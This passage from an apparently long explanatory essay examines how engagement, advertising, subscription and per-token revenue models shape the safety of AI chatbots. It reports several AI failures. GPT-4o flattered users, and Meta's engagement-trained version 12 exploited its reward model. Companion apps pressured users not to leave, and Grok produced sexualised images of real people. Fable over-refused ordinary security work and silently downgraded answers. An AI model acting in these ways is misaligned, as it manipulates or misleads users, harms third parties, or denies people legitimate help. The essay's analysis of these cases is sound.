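- OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss exactly that problem.
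- OpenAI says that people in the A/B test liked the model, and mentions only in general terms that such tests look at "usage patterns". The Times reports that HH specifically raised daily return visits.
- OpenAI describes the version it restored as more balanced. According to the Times, this version, called GG, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

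The first two differences may be partly a matter of wording, because a Slack discussion is not a formal test result and return visits are a usage pattern. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the episode as an oversight, and readers cannot check what the anonymous employees said. But Altman's post is public, and it supports the Times on the third difference.

The return rate is the most relevant evidence for a link to revenue. OpenAI's own account describes a technical mistake with user ratings, which a charity could also make. If the Times is right, the return rate, a commercial measure, also influenced OpenAI's decision to release HH. Neither account says that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training.

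The A/B test could also miss serious harm to a small group of users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a test with 100,000 people, that would be about 70. Even if a new model made all of them much worse, the average would hardly change, and if they also talked to it for many more hours, their extra use would count as a small success.

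### Pressure for engagement before the ads

In 2025, OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT through subscriptions and business customers, and needed it to keep growing to justify investors' funding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

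The safer version was GPT-5, which some subscribers disliked because it was less validating than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it was better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI had therefore released a safer but less popular model, which a company that cared only about engagement would not have done on purpose. The memo shows that OpenAI was uncomfortable with this trade-off two months later, but it does not show that the company lowered any safety standard to reach the 5% target.

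Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The priorities included personalisation, speed and reliability, and Turley spoke of making ChatGPT "more intuitive and personal", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI thus considered growth urgent enough to delay its ads. It still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and struggled to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

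These dates rule out existing ad revenue as the source of the pressure, but not the prospect of future ad revenue. A company that expects to sell ads later has a reason to build its audience first, and OpenAI clearly had such plans by December 2025. Even without ads, subscriptions, competition and investors are enough to explain why it wanted people to come back.

### A model trained to be engaging

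Meta, which gets almost all its revenue from ads, has published the most explicit account of training a chat model for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. Paid annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would send another message within ten minutes. It selected training examples using the predictions of further messages and thumbs-up reactions.

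Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Training had pushed version 12 toward answers that the reward model overrated. Before release, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on messages from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but in only 43.7% of comparisons on messages from internal testing.

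Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This rule protects engagement rather than the user, because it would catch a model that scores well without keeping people talking but miss one that keeps them talking by flattering them. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list for checking answers include false refusals, preachy tone and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy. False refusals were one of the two most common faults, and annotators had to mark them in every round. This fits the earlier argument that companies have a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal whatever their revenue model.

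Meta also ran safety classifiers and had testers attack each model before release, so engagement was not its only criterion. The characters are meant for entertainment and companionship, so it is less surprising that Meta trained them to be engaging. The paper does not show that Meta trains its general assistant in the same way.

Experiments on real users are slow, so researchers are looking for alternatives. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that simulates users, built from the logs of 2.5 million people on a Chinese-language platform. It predicts from a person's history whether they will like, share or dislike the next item. Those predictions can then serve as a reward for training other models. The simulator covers reactions to posts rather than conversations, but a similar one for assistants would let a company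 run thousands of rounds of optimisation for engagement before any real user saw the result.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

Optimising for engagement produces sycophancy only if sycophancy brings people back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In one test, they used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel and the community had decided that they were. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

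They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a quarrel and read either an answer that took their side or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. People also rated the sycophantic answers higher and trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

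The 13% is the difference between average ratings on a seven-point scale. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did not measure how many people came back. According to a preprint of their paper, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Real assistants are rarely so severe, and an honest but kind answer might lose much less goodwill. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation, and that approval makes them less willing to make up with others. It is weaker evidence of how many users a company would lose if its assistant were candid but tactful.

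In any case, some of the harm falls on people other than the user, which makes it an externality in the sense used earlier. If a man decides after a chat that he owes his brother no apology, the brother is worse off, and neither a thumbs-up nor a return rate records this.

### Goodbyes

Some chatbots discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks. The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, in which a language model played the user, chatted for four rounds and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

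The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The audit does not prove that any company designed these replies. A model that has learned to play a clingy character may produce them unprompted, particularly on apps where users write the characters.

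De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, on a scale up to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit |
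|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something left to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The researchers found that curiosity explained the effect of the hint and that anger explained many of the other extra messages. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed a moment longer just to be polite.

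The crude replies seem likely to drive users away. The hint, which worked best, did not raise people's intention to quit. A company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long attachment.

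### What ads would change

The value of such a reply depends on the revenue model. The hint produced about 3.4 extra messages. At the invented prices from the earlier worked example, each message costs half a cent in computing and brings in 1 cent of ad revenue, so an ad-funded company gains about 1.7 cents each time. A subscription company loses the same amount, unless the reply also makes people less likely to cancel. If preventing a cancellation saves one month's profit of $18.50, the company would have to prevent one in roughly every 1,100 goodbyes to break even.

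As in that example, the ad-funded company also loses much less when an annoyed user leaves. Advertising makes engagement valuable even among users who will never pay, who are most of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic gives a version of this argument as a reason for keeping ads out of Claude, saying that ads reward time spent.

The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. The three companion apps with ads put pressure on users in 43% of goodbyes, against 29% for the two without ads, which sold paid extras. But Chai, one of the three with ads, had the lowest rate of all five. With so few apps, other differences between them could explain the gap. A much better test would compare how ChatGPT ends conversations with people who see ads and people who do not, before and after February 2026.

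Revenue models other than ads can also reward extra messages. Anderson and colleagues list usage-based pricing and retention targets among the pressures that favour continued use when less would be better for the person.

### When coming back is a good sign

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson told the Times that return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This is true for many uses. Someone who asks for help with spreadsheets every morning, for example, has probably found that the answers work.

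Return visits are harder to interpret when people come for comfort. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who relied on general chatbots for emotional support. Several could not afford therapy or had lost access to it, and they valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. Participants also described dependency and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. A return visit by one of these people could be a sign of help, dependency or, often, both. The sample is small and includes only people who already used chatbots this way, so it can't be used to estimate how common help or dependency is.

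Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

Extra messages cost companies money, which is another reason to doubt that they want endless conversations, at least on plans without ads. But they may still want people to return often. The goal in the October memo was more daily users, and someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who talks for five hours. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, which protects users and saves computing without reducing the number of daily users.

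A further objection, made in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), is that some sycophancy tests penalise good listening. A receptive answer acknowledges the other person's view and may still disagree, as when a friend says she understands why you were angry but thinks you should apologise. Common tests count validation and a positive tone as signs of sycophancy, so they can mistake a receptive answer for flattery.

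Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human answers from the same Reddit forum to be more receptive while still telling the poster that he was in the wrong. The rewrites kept this verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as clearly more sycophantic. In an experiment, 200 people rated the rewritten human answers 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the originals. Rewriting answers written by a model, which were usually receptive already, raised their ratings by only 0.13 points. People who agreed that the poster was in the wrong also liked the receptive versions.

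This criticism barely affects the main results of Cheng and colleagues, who measured whether a model endorsed the user's actions, not how warmly it spoke. It matters more for promises like OpenAI's to test for sycophancy before each release, because a badly chosen test could lead a company to hold back a tactful model and release a cold but sycophantic one.

Isley and colleagues propose a test that ignores tone. They describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once from the user's point of view and once neutrally. Each case scores 1 if the model blames the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the user less, and 0.5 if there is no difference. An average above 0.5 means the model tends to side with the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. These 2026 models did not favour the user in moral quarrels, but the test covers only one kind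 of deference.

The results also suggest that a company can win people over without telling them they are right, but that this depends on the method. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to take the user's side. When they had it reach its judgement first and then rewrite the answer more receptively, the score stayed at 0.48. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings does not separate tone from judgement in this way, because a rating does not show whether the user liked the answer's kindness or its verdict.

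## Flat subscriptions and the fear of cancellation

A company that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to keep answers short and limit heavy use, since every message costs it money. It also has an opposing reason to do whatever keeps people subscribed, even if that is bad for them or others.

### Light users and heavy users

In the worked example, the invented prices are a $20 monthly fee and a cost to the company of half a cent per message. At those prices, the company keeps $19.75 from a subscriber who sends 50 messages a month and loses $10 on one who sends 6,000. It makes the most from a subscriber who keeps paying but forgets about the service.

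Hardly anyone types 6,000 messages a month, but software agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, can easily use as much computing. An agent can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). If an ordinary prompt costs half a cent, a task that uses 1,000 times as many tokens costs $5, and the company loses money on a subscriber who runs five in a month.

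The research firm SemiAnalysis tested this in June 2026 by running coding and other long tasks on paid plans until it reached the weekly limits. TechSpot reports that full use of a $200 plan would cost up to $14,000 at OpenAI's API prices and about $8,000 at Anthropic's. Developers pay these prices, so the companies' own costs are presumably lower. SemiAnalysis assumed that tokens sell for four times what they cost to produce, an assumption the technology blog DSHR (2026) calls implausible.

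The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that computing costs a quarter of the API price. If *S* is the fee, *V* the API price of everything the plan allows, and *k* the cost of computing as a share of that price, the company breaks even on a subscriber who uses a fraction *S*/(*kV*) of the allowance. For OpenAI's top plan, that is 200/(0.25 × 14,000), or 5.7%. The last column of the table shows the result if computing costs half the API price.

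| Plan | Break-even use, if computing costs a quarter of the API price | Break-even use, if it costs half |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro 5x | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude Pro and Max 5x | About 20% | About 10% |
| Claude Max 20x | About 10% | About 5% |

A plan can still make money overall if enough light users pay for the heavy ones, and these estimates do not show how many of each there are. Simon Willison, a software developer and heavy user, found in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that his two $100 plans had given him $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days. On SemiAnalysis's assumption, serving him cost the two companies about $545, so together they lost about $345.

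Companies limit these losses by capping use. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (최, 2026), a Korean guide to the $20 plans, explains that Claude Pro has a limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. ChatGPT Plus also has five-hour limits on its work and coding tools. OpenAI estimates that these limits allow 5 to 45 messages to its best model, GPT-6 Astra, or 250 to 2,000 to a lighter one. Subscribers who run out can wait, switch to a cheaper model or buy credits, which Anthropic prices at API rates. Flat subscriptions have therefore become partly metered for the heaviest users.

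These limits do little to help people who talk to an assistant too much. Someone who sends 1,000 short messages a month for companionship costs the provider about $5 in the example and remains profitable. Computing costs therefore give the provider much less reason to limit emotional dependence than heavy coding.

### Do refusals make people cancel?

A refusal saves half a cent of computing, which is tiny compared with the value of a subscriber. Suppose that 5% of subscribers cancel each month, another invented figure. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months and, at $18.50 a month, is worth $370. If refusing a borderline request raises the chance that a subscriber cancels by one in 10,000, the refusal costs the company an average of 3.7 cents and saves half a cent. A company that bears 10% of the harm therefore gains from refusing only if the answer would cause more than 32 cents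 of harm on average.

For the ad-funded company in the same example, the threshold is only about 8 cents. By refusing, it loses half a cent of profit on the message, but its average user is worth just $30 over 20 months. So a subscription company has less reason to prolong a conversation but may have more reason to grant a risky request, especially when the person harmed would be a stranger with no subscription to cancel.

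There seems to be no public data on how many subscribers cancel because of refusals or usage limits. The available evidence is anecdotal and mostly concerns coding tools. The AI Downside's *The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour* (2026) collected a week of complaints from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Several people had cancelled subscriptions to Claude or the coding tool Cursor, for reasons including pricing and unannounced changes of model. One complaint was about a model that refused and lectured while using up the quota.

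TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which draws on 14 discussion threads, found that talk of cancelling was loudest where plans deduct the use of expensive models from a fixed allowance at API rates. Neither site counted cancellations, and people who post about leaving are not typical subscribers. Programmers seem to complain more about limits than about refusals. People who use an assistant for advice or company may well differ, and the best evidence about them comes from cases where a company took away something they liked.

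### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika is a companion app made by the company Luka. In early 2023 it had about 250,000 paying subscribers, who could make the chatbot a romantic partner for $69.99 a year. Many used it for erotic chat, which Luka began to block that February. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the order was the reason for the block.

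Users described the change as a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka restored erotic chat, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. A fear of cancellation would explain this limit, since newer customers had never had the feature and could not cancel over losing it. It also fits Kuyda's explanation that the abrupt change had hurt people who were attached to their chatbots. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had lacked effective age checks.

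In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users called the new model "cold" and "robotic". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Free users, who had no subscription to cancel, did not get it back, though OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the cost of running another model for them.

The protest had practical as well as emotional causes. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of them. Other posts came from people whose work depended on GPT-4o and who had received no warning. Paying customers in particular objected to losing their choice of tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,000 posts, 30% of which were about experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI.

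OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o's April 2025 update for flattery, and the model that replaced GPT-4o was better at detecting mental health problems. Restoring GPT-4o gave subscribers what they asked for, but it was probably the less safe model for some of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A company that fears cancellations would then find the model hardest to take away from the users it affects most.

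OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's importance to subscribers, because it includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, the share among paying users was about 2%. OpenAI accepted the risk of losing some of these subscribers, though by then the risk was much smaller than it had been in August.

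### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He had earlier cited the lack of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI passing up growth for the good of its users, so he evidently thought sexual content would attract people.

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's well-being advisory board had opposed the feature unanimously and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users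 at 100 million a week, so that error rate would have let in 12 million minors if it held for all of them.

According to Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release an adult content option for ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the option still had no launch date in September.

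OpenAI thus gave up, at least for now, something many adults wanted and might have paid for. It may have acted out of self-interest, since a scandal involving children could have cost far more than the feature would have earned. But the case shows that the wish to keep subscribers does not always determine what a company does, especially when investors also see the risk. Blocking a feature before launch is also easier than removing it later, because nobody has yet subscribed to get it.

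### Grok's paywall

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. From 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 and extrapolated from these to estimate a total of 23,000.

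X had offered the image tools free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 8 January it restricted them to paying subscribers, though the separate Grok app remained free.

A paywall has some merit as a safety measure. Most people do not pay for X, so far fewer could make images, and Conger and colleagues report that the number fell significantly. Subscribers also leave payment details, which could help to identify anyone who breaks the law. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, doubted this in an interview for *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). He pointed out that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identification helps only after somebody has made the image.

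According to Nolan, the British prime minister's spokesperson objected that X had merely turned a tool for making illegal pictures into "a premium service". X earns nothing extra from each image under a flat fee. But if some people subscribe because of what the image tools let them do, a stricter refusal policy would cost X their fees. When the tools were free, X risked losing only those users' traffic.

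In mid-January X went further and said that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing, but the problem continued. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and was able to examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3%), Grok had complied with a request for a sexualised image of a real person. In 57 of the 1,526, the users said that they were the person in the picture.

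Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they have no comparable data from before the paywall, so their results do not show that the share fell from 41% to 3%. The results are more useful for judging whether being identifiable deters users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each in the sample alone. If the paywall worked as announced, these were paying customers whom X could have identified from their payment details. X either did not notice the pattern or did not act on it quickly.

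Companies need staff to notice such patterns. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A paywall brings in money that could pay for more moderation, but nothing obliges the company to spend it that way.

Governments did not treat the paywall as a solution. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. California opened an investigation, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Ofcom, the British media regulator, began its own on 12 January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content but had issued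 no provisional finding.

The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing law. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

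### How far a subscription serves the user

There is a good argument that subscriptions give a company the right incentives. The person who uses the assistant also pays for it, and no advertiser pays the company to influence her. Each month she can decide whether the help was worth $20, and she can switch if a competitor's assistant is better. The company earns nothing by prolonging a conversation, so its ideal answer solves her problem quickly and leaves her glad to have paid. If it takes no commission, it also gains nothing by recommending the more expensive of two flights.

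The argument works best when subscribers can judge the result, as programmers can by running the code, and less well for advice about a quarrel or an illness. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship. Subscribers can be satisfied with that kind of approval, or with a companion that makes it easier to avoid other people, and keep paying for it. The company then has an incentive to provide it, even though it may not be good for them.

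The argument also leaves out everyone but the subscriber. The people who used Grok to make undressed images of strangers got the images they wanted, and most of their victims had no say in whether X kept the feature. Even a victim who pays may have little influence. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that after she complained about such images of herself, X took away her paid status without refunding the $8 monthly fee.

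## Metered sales to developers and businesses

Businesses that use a model through an API usually pay by the token, so the seller loses revenue whenever a safety rule blocks a request. Sales to businesses are the main source of income for some AI companies. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that enterprises supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. In October Anthropic published a prospectus for a planned public share offering, which shows revenue of $16.3 billion from metered use and subscriptions in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

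### What billing by the token rewards

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens of output. It earns half a cent from a 500-token answer, 2 cents from a 2,000-token answer, and almost nothing from a one-line refusal. If an agent pauses to ask whether it should delete a folder, the provider earns nothing more from that task until somebody replies.

Sellers have less incentive to pad answers when buyers see the bill. A business mostly cares what a finished task costs, and it can try the same task on a competitor's model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic would be unlikely to promote this if long answers were a reliable way to earn more, although cheaper tasks may also lead customers to buy more of them.

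Losing a customer costs a provider far more than losing a request. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts above $1 million a year. At the prices in the earlier example, where a message costs half a cent and sells for 2 cents, a customer who spends $1 million a year is worth $750,000 a year to the provider, as much as it would lose by blocking 50 million messages.

The cost of a refusal also depends on how busy the provider's computers are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If the computers would otherwise stand idle, blocking a message saves the provider nothing and loses it the full 2 cents. If capacity is scarce, the provider can sell it to someone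 else and loses little.

Providers often know less about the people who use their models through an API than about their own subscribers. All of a tutoring app's requests may arrive under the app's account, so the provider may not be able to tell whether 50 alarming messages came from one student or 50. A company that builds on the API knows more about its users, but it also writes the system prompt and may cause harm itself, as in the experiments where models promoted payday loans on a company's instructions.

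### A model of shared responsibility

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how a provider and its business customers divide the work of preventing accidents. One provider sells access to several competing firms, and everyone maximises profit. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
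3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The number of accidents grows in proportion to the tokens a firm uses, so each unit it sells carries the same expected accident cost. A firm's total cost per unit is

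*a* + *b*/*N*ᵝ.

Here *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's product, *a* is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as *N* grows. These symbols are unrelated to those in the general profit formula.

In an invented case, four firms sell similar products, at 0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. With β = 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. A batch of safety data costs a firm $1,000, and accidents cost it $10 million divided by *N*. If *k* is the number of batches it collects, it wants to minimise

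$10,000,000/*N* + $1,000*k*.

The firm does best at *N* = 100. Accidents then cost it $100,000, and another batch would cost $1,000 but save only about $990.

The firms' combined profit would be highest at about 58. A firm with more accidents has higher costs and loses sales to its rivals. With these numbers, the three rivals together gain $2 for every $3 the firm loses, so the industry loses only $1. Each firm ignores its rivals' gain and invests to avoid the full $3 loss, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

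If customers' benefits from the firms' products also count, the best safety level rises to 95. This measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers or anyone else, so it doesn't show that the firms are too careful at 100. More competitors can also mean less safety. With eight firms instead of four, each sells less and has less to lose from accidents, so its preferred level falls to about 80.

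### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's data improves the model for every firm, but it suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data. Suppose the provider pays $100 a batch, a tenth of what a firm pays, and adds the square root of *n* to each firm's *N*. The value of *n* starts at 1, for the safety the model already has, and rises by 1 with each of the provider's batches. The provider and the firms have equal bargaining power.

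| | Fee per token | Lump-sum fee | Highest combined profit, given the firms' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's batches | 53 | 99 | 399 |
| Their worth to each firm, in its own batches | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Batches each firm adds | 93 | 90 | 80 |
| Effective safety data per firm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total spending on data | $376,000 | $370,000 | $360,000 |

The provider pays for its data before it bargains with firms over fees. A safer model lets it charge more, but the firms keep part of the benefit. With a lump-sum fee, the provider recovers 50 cents of every dollar that its data saves them, so it stops paying for data long before further batches cease to be worth their cost. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to add more data, but each bargains alone.

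A fee per token recovers only about 37 cents of each dollar saved. It raises the firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells less and loses about $1.36 for each dollar the provider collects. A lump sum does not affect how much the firm produces, so the provider can recover more and invests more in safety. Tsoy calls the lump-sum version "subscription-based", but unlike people who buy flat plans for themselves, the firm still pays the computing cost of every token on top of the fixed sum.

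In this example, the provider's low investment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because each firm makes up the difference. If enough firms share a model, however, the provider invests enough that the firms add nothing. Safety then depends on the provider alone, and any shortfall reaches users. Much the same is probably true for small app makers that do no safety training of their own.

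### The effects of a minimum standard

A regulator could set a minimum for the finished product. A minimum of 80 would change nothing in the example, because the firms already choose 100. A minimum of 120 would cut accidents per token by a sixth and reduce combined profit by about $14,000 per firm.

If the regulator instead set a minimum of 399 batches for the provider's model, a provider paid by the token would spend about $35,000 more, and the firms would reduce their own data until each was back at 100. Combined profit would rise, but products would be no safer. They would become safer only if the minimum reached about 10,000 batches, because the provider's data alone would then give each firm more than it wants.

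In Tsoy's model, neither standard lowers the total investment in safety. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that weak regulation could backfire, which Tsoy attributes to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of downstream competition and bargaining. A very strict standard could still make firms give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents would raise *b*, and in the example a fourfold increase would double the safety data. Subsidies for data would also help but would cost public money. Tsoy assumes throughout that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

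The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Commercial incentives may be weakest for such risks, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

In the main version, only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable. But neither version gives the companies a reason to prevent harm that costs them nothing, such as fraud against a stranger who never learns which model wrote the message.

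The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the product less useful. But customers find a product less useful when it refuses their harmless requests, and much of the real conflict between safety and sales comes from rules that hinder customers.

### What business buyers ask for

The complaints companies report fit the model fairly well. Anthropic's prospectus lists reasons a business might hesitate to use Claude, including fabricated answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of models that customers have built their work around. When Anthropic released its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers complained mainly about price and how long the company kept their data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

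Security specialists also complained about over-refusal. *AI Waves 13* describes how Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that Fable refused almost anything related to hacking, even a request to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that a request for secure code could count as cyber work and lead to a downgraded answer. The classifiers also scanned files and search results, so they could block a request because of text the user had not typed. Anthropic conceded that it had made them too strict and promised fewer false alarms.

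Researchers objected even more to weakened answers that came without notice. The research platform alphaXiv pointed out that a scientist who receives such an answer cannot tell whether a failed result came from the idea, the code or the provider. Fable now refuses or reroutes such requests openly. Rerouting a request to a weaker model also has a commercial advantage over refusing it, because the provider can still bill for an answer.

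All these demands concern harm that would affect the buyer. A debt collector would pay for a model that does not leak borrowers' files, because the collector would have to explain a leak to regulators and clients. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to frighten people into paying debts they do not owe. Buyers take outsiders' interests into account only when the law, publicity or their own conscience makes them do so. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since the banks that buy these models are also likely victims.

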